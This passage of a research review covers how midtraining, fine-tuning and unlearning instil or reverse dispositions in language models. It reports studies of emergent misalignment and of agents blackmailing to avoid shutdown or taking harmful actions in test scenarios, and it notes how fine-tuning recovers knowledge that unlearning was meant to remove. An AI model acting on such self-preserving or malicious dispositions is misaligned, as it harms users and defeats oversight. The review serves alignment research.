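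The type of fine-tuning also mattered. For this comparison, the researchers midtrained a base Gemma model and added the resulting change in its parameters to the public chat version. After SFT on silent examples, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full results table. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of voyages, without written reasoning, they raised it by 8 points, and the models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the charter-trained model could reason first, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew.

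This may be because SFT supplies the answers, while reinforcement learning strengthens whichever successful approach the model already tends to try. Even before fine-tuning, this charter-trained model chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, so rewarding both motives equally could have favoured profit. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their control model was also trained on fewer midtraining tokens, which partly confounds the comparison.

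### Rules that appear only in the documents

Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they would like documents to cover the rest. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, but two of the rules never affected the answer. Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the charter documents. On voyages where the other two rules determined the answer, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's from 26% to 37%.

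This effect is real, but even it may depend on demonstrations. About half of the documents contained a worked case. Replacing the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions reduced the benefit in both models. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the researchers removed the worked cases for all the rules from the documents and then fine-tuned the model on silent examples. The charter rate was 37%, compared with 65% for the original documents and 22% for the control. Much of the apparent learning from principles may therefore be learning from examples in another format.

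### Later data that agree with the documents

Midtraining looks more useful when the fine-tuning supports it. In Model Spec Midtraining (Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a model first trains on documents that explain how it should behave and why, then on conversations that follow the same specification. In one demonstration, the documents linked a fondness for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. Identical fine-tuning examples in favour of cream cheese were meant to teach different broader values, depending on the documents.

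Baines and colleagues repeated this demonstration on six models. They measured how much the documents and the fine-tuning achieved together beyond what each achieved alone. Of the 12 comparisons, six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed no reliable effect. The documents alone had often already shifted the values.

The second replication is more relevant here because it mixed examples that opposed the specification with ones that followed it. It measured how often a model took harmful actions in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. The original Qwen2.5-32B chat model did so 67% of the time. After midtraining and fine-tuning on about 10,000 conversations that followed the specification, the rate was 6%. Replacing 2% of those conversations with opposing ones raised the rate to 31%, and replacing 20% returned it to the original 67%.

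In both experiments, about 200 or fewer conflicting examples substantially weakened the documents' effect. A 2% share of conflicting examples undid only about two fifths of the improvement when the remaining examples agreed with the documents, but the same share removed most of the documents' effect in the shipping experiment. Qwen3-32B was even more resistant, returning to its original rate only when 80% of the conversations opposed the specification. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but examples that agree with the documents provide evidence that neutral examples don't.

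Without midtraining, the agreeing conversations brought Qwen2.5-32B's rate down only to 44%, and a 2% share of opposing conversations pushed it back up to 65%. So midtraining added resistance, though less than Chloe Li and colleagues had reported. In their graph of opposing examples, the midtrained model's rate started at about 50%, which left little room for it to rise. When Baines and colleagues tested the released model, they measured 3%, close to the 5% reported elsewhere in the original paper.

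In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. In a test where an AI agent could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

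The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Even a model that hadn't been trained on the documents became better aligned during it. This is good evidence that the effects of the two kinds of training add together, but it doesn't show whether the documents' effect would survive rewards for harmful behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments encourage cheating.

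They also quantify overriding what they believe is a pretrained disposition. They think Claude's earlier safety training, which was mostly chat, left it unprepared to act as an agent, so in unfamiliar scenarios it fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this account.

Training directly on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%. Just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice did equally well. The advice had to be rewritten to fit the constitution, because without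 that step the rate was 19%.

The amount of data needed thus varied by a factor of 28 depending on the content of the examples. The content also affected how broadly behavior changed. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of a separate automated audit, whereas the advice data improved both.

### Later data that leave the disposition out

The silent examples in the shipping experiment brought out the charter motive because they were about assigning crews and every answer fitted the charter. Training on unrelated subjects doesn't support an earlier disposition in this way, and can erode it even if no example contradicts it.

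In their wash-out test, de la Fuente and Conmy compared two released versions of Qwen3-32B from the work on Model Spec Midtraining. Both had gone through alignment fine-tuning, but only one had also been midtrained. They trained both versions on generic questions with answers from the original Qwen3-32B. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. There was only one run of each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

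The order of training also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed about 3,000 generic examples into the alignment fine-tuning from the start, the model misbehaved in only 4% of the scenarios. In an older run that added generic examples afterwards, the rate was 41%, about the same as the original model's. The runs differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that unrelated data do little harm when mixed with examples of the desired behaviour.

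Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that midtraining did not give lasting protection. They trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents linking AI with compassion for animals or a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A language model graded each resulting model's reasoning about animal welfare, and the table shows the scores after further training on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

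| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model's lead was nearly gone after 2,500 examples and no longer significant after 5,000. Both models' scores rose between those points, so the loss of the lead doesn't mean that the compassion had gone. The initial lead is also less impressive because the document-trained model had learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, compared with 0.19 million for the other model.

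It is unclear why this effect faded faster than the one in Qwen3-32B. The Llama model was smaller and had been through chat training before it was trained on the documents. It also wasn't fine-tuned on examples of the new disposition afterward, whereas the midtrained Qwen model was fine-tuned on nearly 10,000. In a related experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion the way ordinary SFT did, so the kind of unrelated training probably matters too.

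Baines and colleagues saw similar erosion with a made-up programming language called Python 4. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on about 200 million tokens of documents describing the language, then fine-tuned it on programs that used only four of its eight unusual rules. Before fine-tuning, the model applied the other four rules in 75% of the tests designed for them. This fell to 68% after fine-tuning on 256 examples and to 50% after 1,024. Fine-tuning on programs that neither used nor broke those four rules was apparently enough to make the model use them less.

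The most demanding test of this kind is in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of either the good-AI or the bad-AI documents that Tice and colleagues had written. Each copy then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

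On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues had used, the two copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, both usually matched or beat a copy trained on neither set of documents, and the good-AI copy did not consistently outscore the bad-AI one. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score. The documents therefore had the least influence in the settings that differed most from them. Outside the multiple-choice questions, further reinforcement learning changed the alignment scores more than the choice of documents did.

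## Experiments that train a behaviour in and then reverse it

The midtraining experiments trained models on documents and then on examples that conflicted with them. A more symmetrical test is to fine-tune a model toward a behaviour and then away from it. If the pretrained state pulls a model back, reversing the behaviour should take less data than training it in. Ji and colleagues, who proposed the elasticity theorem to explain such a pull, ran two experiments to look for it.

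### Training forward and backward

The first experiment fine-tuned a base model for one pass over a dataset and saved a copy after each third of the data. Each copy then answered new prompts. For a given pair of copies, the experiment trained the later copy on the earlier copy's answers, a step backward, and the earlier copy on the later copy's answers, a step forward. It then compared the training loss in each direction, which is high when a model predicts its training text badly. For Llama2-7B and a general instruction dataset, the loss for the first two copies was 0.1589 going backward and 0.2018 going forward.

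The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The gap was under 1.5% in six cases, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance. Ji and colleagues call this resistance, meaning that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution.

There are at least two other explanations. One is that the two directions use different text. A model's average loss on a text can't fall below the text's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. If the earlier copy writes more predictable answers, any model will have a lower loss on them. Training the same copy on both sets of answers would show how much of the gap comes from the text alone.

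The other explanation is that the later copy had already trained on everything the earlier copy had seen, so going backward returned it to a recent state, while the earlier copy had to learn something new to go forward. This would favour the backward direction even if models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. The experiment also measured loss rather than the amount of data required, so it doesn't show how many fewer examples the backward direction needs.

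### Longer training and faster falls

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. In one version, the positive examples were favourable film reviews, and the score was the share of the model's own reviews that a classifier labelled favourable. In the other, the positive examples were safe answers in conversation.

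Models given more training on positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster over the first few negative examples and ended up worse. Ji and colleagues call this fast fall "rebound". The decline then slowed, a pattern that ordinary gradient descent can also produce.

The worse final scores are more interesting because the one-parameter learner can't produce them. In that learner, a model that starts higher has to pass through the other model's starting score on its way down and then follows the same path, so it can never overtake the other model. Something besides the current score must therefore have differed between the models. A pull toward pretraining doesn't obviously explain the overtaking either, because it should bring both models back to the same place.

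Training on 10,000 favourable reviews may have taught the model how to write a film review as well as how to praise a film. If so, it would need fewer examples to learn to write unfavourable ones. Replacing the favourable reviews in the first stage with neutral ones would test this.

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. More pretraining had the same effect in TinyLlama, a small open model, both across versions saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and across earlier ones saved after 0.1 to 1 trillion. The trend also held when they used DPO instead of SFT for the negative stage, at least on film reviews.

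Ji and colleagues take both trends as signs of elasticity. Their theorem includes the amount of pretraining, which affects how fast the fit to the alignment data changes relative to the fit to the pretraining data, but it has no term for model size. The trends could also arise because larger models and models with more pretraining tend to learn new tasks, such as writing negative reviews, from fewer examples. Larger models again showed the stronger effect when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, which fits both explanations.

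### Reversal from either side

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested whether bad behaviour is as easy to reverse as good behaviour. Its experiments used base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, after some ordinary instruction training. Some models were taught to give safe answers and then trained on unsafe ones, while others were taught to give harmful advice and then trained on correct advice.

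Both kinds of model quickly returned to their original behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. A few training steps on good advice removed most of the misaligned behaviour. Ji and colleagues instead found that the models with the longest first stage lost the new behaviour fastest. In both studies, more training in the first stage did not protect the new behaviour against reversal.

The symmetry is evidence against a special tendency toward bad behaviour. It is weaker evidence against a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, because the second stage moved the model back toward its baseline in both cases. A better test would start with a fine-tuned model and compare equal-sized changes toward and away from the baseline.

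The theory behind these experiments predicts that a behaviour is easier to reverse if the model learned it from a narrow set of responses. To test this, the researchers taught models to refuse using four sets of answers to the same prompts: a single fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary varied refusals, and refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets were less safe after this first stage. When compared from the same level of safety, they also lost their safety training faster in the second stage, even when it consisted of ordinary instructions.

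Written-out refusals are longer than stock sentences, so the models with more varied data probably also trained on more tokens. The comparison between one stock sentence and ten largely avoids this problem. In the experiments with LIMA's data, variety seemed to make fine-tuning more effective. Here it also seems to have made the result last longer.

### A reversed behaviour comes back faster

After training a behaviour in and then reversing it, the researchers added a third stage, training on the first-stage data again to test whether reversal had returned the models to their original condition. The behaviour came back faster in models whose first stage had been longer. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* calls this "rehearsal priming".

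A model that had kept some of the behaviour would have a head start, so the researchers matched the models on visible behaviour. They checked each model at every step of the second stage and picked the point where its score had returned to the pretrained baseline. The match was within half a percentage point for safety and film reviews, and within three points for misaligned advice because that test had only 44 prompts. The effect appeared in all four settings: safe answers, misaligned advice, and film reviews in both directions.

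The models' predictions also retained a trace of the first stage. The table gives the geometric mean probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to each token of its first-stage data once its behaviour was back at the baseline. These figures are converted from the log-probabilities in one of three runs.

| Steps in the first stage | Favourable film reviews | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training or reversal) | 5.0% | 25.3% |
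| 128 | 5.5% | 31.6% |
| 256 | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| 512 | 5.6% | 34.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.6% | 35.3% |

If reversal restored the pretrained distribution, every row would match the first, but none did in any run. The probability generally rose with the length of the first stage, although the results for misaligned advice were noisier. The paper concludes that elasticity may still be real but can't be the whole explanation.

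Part of this trace may come from general familiarity with the material. The model in the first row had trained on no film reviews in either stage, while the others had trained on both favourable and unfavourable ones. Most of the increase for film reviews came between 0 and 128 steps, where this difference matters most. The later increases are better evidence that the first stage had a lasting effect, and they are substantial for safe answers. But models with a longer first stage may also have needed a longer second stage to reach the baseline, which would have given them more practice with similar text.

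Whatever the mechanism, the number of examples needed to train in a behaviour depends on the model's training history as well as its present behaviour. A developer can restore lost safety training with little fine-tuning, but a model that has recovered from misalignment can also become misaligned again after a few training steps on bad data.

### Emergent misalignment and its correction

A small amount of later training can undo a model's safety training, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this loss of refusals from emergent misalignment, which spreads far beyond the topic of the training data but has been surprisingly easy to correct.

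The best-known reversal is in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. When they trained it on correct health advice instead, which was unrelated to code, the score was 0.5% after the same number of steps.

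The paper reports using 120 examples of secure code, but 35 steps of four examples each make 140, and a summary table lists 200. Depending on which figure is right, the correction used between a fiftieth and a thirtieth as many examples as the original training.

This ratio is a problem for the simplest version of the character model, in which evidence from each example adds up. If 6,000 examples had each made a malicious character a little more likely, cancelling their effect with 140 good examples would require each good one to provide more than 40 times as much evidence as each bad one. A simpler explanation is that, under gradient descent, further examples of insecure code barely change a model that already predicts such code well, so a small part of the 6,000 may have caused most of the misalignment. The size of the training set is therefore not a measure of the minimum number of examples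 needed to produce the misalignment.

The correction was also consistent with GPT-4o's extensive earlier training as an assistant. Warstadt and colleagues had similarly found that RoBERTa needed only a few examples to adopt a rule that pretraining already favoured. A hundred-odd examples may therefore be enough to return GPT-4o to its usual character, but this doesn't show that they could give it a new one.

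The correction doesn't have to match the topic of the bad data either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) paired each of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. They misaligned models on one combination and corrected them on another. How far misalignment spread depended heavily on the task, with advice and tutoring affecting each other most. But good data from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero.

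Askin and colleagues found the same asymmetry with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's predictions. In one version, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens. Misaligned teachers, whose misalignment rate averaged 83%, raised a Llama student's rate from 7% to 67%. Aligned teachers returned misaligned students almost to their original rates. They suggest that the students' earlier safety training made the return easier. If so, models tend to return to their post-trained state, which the elasticity theorem does not cover.

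The very small numbers may not apply in every setting. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples also seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the effect to a difference in response length between the good and bad data. After they equalised the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and correction. A superficial difference between the new data and the old can evidently make a correction look quicker or more permanent than it is.

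### What remains after correction

In the GPT-4o experiment, the model corrected with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the original topic reverse the training more thoroughly, while data from other topics mainly suppress its spread. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

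Some misalignment can also remain after much larger corrections. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

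That rate is still very low, so the correction removed nearly all of the behaviour. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked far less well. A model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code appeared aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when given the Python instruction. A model trained on a mixture can learn to behave well in conversation and badly around code because it keeps seeing both kinds of example, whereas nothing reinforces the bad behaviour when the good examples come last.

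Standard tests can also miss the early stages of misalignment. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity that is strongest on text by morally dubious characters. They then trained the model on sets of 6,000 examples, mixing good and bad ones in different proportions. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

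### The influence of the starting model

If emergent misalignment is the return of a pretrained disposition that safety training had covered up, models with and without safety training should respond differently to fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that after SFT on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. After reinforcement learning, however, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary o3-mini. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

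*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions question by question, using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and several kinds of bad data. On the two larger question sets, with 320 and 1,414 questions, the harmlessness scores of the misaligned and pretrained models had an average correlation of 0.30, enough to account for about 9% of the variation. The typical scores also usually differed, so narrow fine-tuning had not simply restored the pretrained model.

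The models' internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, predicted later scores better. It accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in those scores, whether the recording came from the pretrained model or the chat model. Askin and colleagues found higher misalignment rates on questions that leave more room for a coherent bad answer. The internal activity could reflect that property of the question, so the result needn't mean that a pretrained disposition had returned.

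*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the bad characters. It linked the features that controlled misalignment in four open models to stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on this content reliably made a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on the human-written documents themselves did not. The characters may well come from pretraining, but the form of the fine-tuning data strongly affects whether a model starts to act like them.

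Askin and colleagues varied the pretraining prior directly, using an artificial language with tasks that each had two valid answers. They pretrained a small network with the second answer in 32.5% to 100% of the examples, then trained it to give the first answer everywhere. Finally, they trained it to give the second answer in one narrow setting and measured how far the change spread to other topics.

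On the easiest task, pretraining made almost no difference, and the second answer's rate on other topics rose by 15 to 18 percentage points. On the hardest task, it rose by about 7 points with the least pretraining on the second answer and by 15 with the most. This was not just because the narrow training worked better, since the rise on other topics also grew from 20% to 37% of the effect in the trained setting. The earlier preference survived a full round of contrary training, but it showed only on a task that the network had not learned well.

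## Unlearning experiments and the cost of recovering removed knowledge

A model can retain knowledge, like a preference, through later training without showing it in its outputs. This is a problem for machine unlearning, which aims to remove something specific from a trained model, such as a person's private details or facts useful for building weapons, without damaging the rest. A model that stops giving the facts may have lost them or only stopped using them. The amount of data needed to bring them back helps distinguish between these two cases.

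In unlearning research, the "forget set" is the material a model should lose, and the "retain set" is the material it should keep. The surest way to unlearn is to train a new model without the forget set, but this usually takes too much compute, so most methods modify the existing model instead. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so that each step makes the model assign lower probability to the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the network's internal activity on text from the forget set and is meant to preserve it on other text. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

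### Comparing an unlearned model with a newcomer

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has really lost that fact, its parameters after unlearning should be no different from what they would have been if the true date were 1949. Formally,

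$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the parameters before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning method and $I$ the mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity carries any information about the other.

Researchers often test unlearning by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the forget set and measuring how much data it takes to recover the removed knowledge. A model that has lost the knowledge should need as much data as a model that never had it, while one that still has it but doesn't show it in its outputs should need less. Deeb and Roger point out that this measurement is hard to interpret without a reliable baseline, since recovery in fifty steps, for example, could be fast or slow.

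*UnAct* (2026) tested relearning on three image classifiers. Two had unlearned a class of images, each by a different method, and the third, a baseline, had been retrained without that class. The researchers then trained all three for five steps, each with five images of the missing class among others. Accuracy on the class returned to 87.3% with one unlearning method and 33.6% with the other, while the retrained classifier remained at zero.

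### Filtering before training and unlearning afterwards

The cleanest comparison in language models is by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried several ways to keep them from learning biology. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

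| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to a few parameters, then deleting them | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the full dataset, or about 137 million tokens. The strictly filtered model therefore needed about two thirds of that amount, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. RMU had some effect, but most of what the model had learned was evidently still there.

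The last row shows Shilov and colleagues' own method. The model trains on the biology articles, but they update only a small, dedicated part of the network, which the researchers set to zero at the end. A model can apparently train on a subject and still end up close to a model that never trained on it, provided that training kept the knowledge separate. Some of the early resistance to relearning may be due to general damage, since this model was also slightly worse on other subjects. The results also measure only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

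*DETER*, the experiment on suppressing medical knowledge, tested whether training could make a model harder to teach that knowledge than a model that had never been taught it. It filtered out the most medical 20% of the pretraining data, then took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives the number of tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, that each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

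| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression more than doubled the amount of fine-tuning data needed at every model size, compared with either alternative. But the amounts are small, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

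The filtered models in this experiment needed hundreds of times fewer tokens to recover than those of Shilov and colleagues, probably in large part because their target was easier to reach. In Shilov and colleagues' study, the target was the performance on Wikipedia of an unfiltered model that had trained on Wikipedia. In *DETER*, it was the performance on medical papers of an unfiltered model that had trained on educational web pages, so a small amount of fine-tuning on medical papers was enough to match it. The fine-tuning in *DETER* also used whichever learning rate reached the target fastest. The ratios within each study are informative, but a figure such as 92 million tokens is not a general estimate of how much data it takes to learn a subject.

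If a suppressed model needs more training to relearn medicine than a model that never learned it, the difference must come from something other than missing knowledge, such as parameters that have become harder to train on medical text. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than fast relearning is that it was hidden. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, and its protection disappeared when they searched a wide enough range of training settings.

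A model with a higher loss before fine-tuning doesn't necessarily need more fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge. In one variant of *DETER*, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that the optimizer uses to scale its steps. Sharing them raised the 113-million-parameter model's loss on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they were separate. But the two versions took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times the amount for filtering alone.

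In the largest of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with text related to dangerous biology either included or filtered out. They tested the models on factual questions used as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within several hundred steps.

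They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject. This quickly undid a safeguard that, like RMU, disrupted internal activity, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. The text evidently did not teach the missing facts, so the safeguarded model must still have had them.

O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a lot in absolute terms, and they expect obtaining good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt.

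### Facts learned in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Many unlearning tests first fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), Chew, Lu and colleagues compared such facts with ones learned in pretraining, using two models that handle both images and text. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and used the same unlearning settings for each. Performance on the fine-tuned facts collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, but declined much more slowly on the pretrained facts.

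They also argue formally that a developer can remove fine-tuned facts without damaging the model's other knowledge by restoring the parameters from before fine-tuning. Pretrained facts can't be removed this way, and under the argument's assumptions, removing them must damage other knowledge. The claim about fine-tuned facts is true almost by definition. It shows that a way to remove them without damage exists, but not that gradient ascent will find it.

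In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning fine-tuned facts lowered another image-and-text model's score on a general test by at most about 10%, while unlearning pretrained facts lowered it by over 90%. The comparison isn't well matched, because the fine-tuned facts concerned 50 people and the pretrained ones 20, and the researchers mention using LoRA, which limits how much of the network can change, only for the fine-tuned facts. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) also found fine-tuned facts more vulnerable to unlearning than pretrained ones in a text-only model, Llama2-7B.

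Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in fine-tuning were also harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others that could not be inferred from the first group. For facts from pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining, with all three unlearning methods. For invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning, it returned to less than 35% with two of the methods but was still high with the third, RMU.

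The second figure overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those two methods came close to actually removing that knowledge.

The training stage may not be the only cause of these differences, because celebrities also appear in far more documents than invented people do. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) varied the number of appearances within a single stage by training small models on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. After training, the models answered about 80% of new questions correctly for both common and rare people.

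The researchers then used gradient ascent to remove facts about where people worked from the models. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about these facts fell below 20%, both for people mentioned often in the training data and for people mentioned rarely. When the model had to complete a biography instead, it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequently mentioned people. In OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public, unlearning also removed facts faster and more completely when they had appeared at least 100 times less often than the common ones.

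This partly supports the counting model, which predicts that two habits can look equally strong and still differ in how hard they are to change. But scores near the top of their range can hide differences in the underlying probabilities, and the character model could explain those differences. The experiment also measured how much knowledge was left after a fixed amount of unlearning, so it doesn't show whether ten times as many appearances require ten times as much data to undo.

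### How harmless data bring facts back

Unlearned facts can return after fine-tuning on data that don't contain them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this recovery depended more on the form of the sentences than on their topic. They took a Llama 2 model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn the facts about ten of them. They then tried to restore those ten authors' names by fine-tuning on two kinds of data. The first consisted of questions about other details of the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces and jobs. The second consisted of questions about the names of different authors, in the same wording as the test.

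After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors never brought the names back, even though many of those questions contained the names. Training on questions about other authors restored them within a few updates. According to Yoon and colleagues, unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is") and left the names themselves fairly intact. When they rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied refusals also lasted longer than stock ones.

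In an earlier benchmark, topic had appeared to be the main factor in recovery, but the datasets differed in size, so some received more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps and compared each dataset's best result, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about the character, even though it contained no information about him. However, this test scored word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the apparent recovery may have been of phrasing rather than facts. By contrast, the test on authors' names required the exact name.

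Evidence from inside the network also suggests that the facts were hidden. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and found little change in the first two thirds of its layers. Most of the change came in the later layers, closer to the output.

### Objections to relearning tests

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test can itself give a model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. Phi-1.5 predates those authors, so it could not have known the answers to other questions from the same set, yet its accuracy on them also rose. The questions presumably contained patterns that helped it guess.

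Relearning tended to take fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data. The scoring method could also affect whether a model appeared to have recovered the removed knowledge. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter, but often not when scored by the probability of the answer's text.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about prompts optimised by computer search to draw out removed facts. One such prompt was 100 tokens long, enough to hold about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that encoding the correct answers it produced would take about 1,430. This argument is weaker. The search used fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 test questions, so the prompt can hardly have stored the answers to the rest.

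Comparing an unlearned model with a matched model that never learned the removed knowledge answers much of the objection that fine-tuning supplies the knowledge rather than recovering it. If the fine-tuning data teach the facts or reveal patterns in the test, both models benefit. Such help can't explain the gap between 13 and 92 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, because the models trained on the same kind of data and took the same test. The retrained classifier's zero score in *UnAct* is equally hard to dismiss on these grounds.

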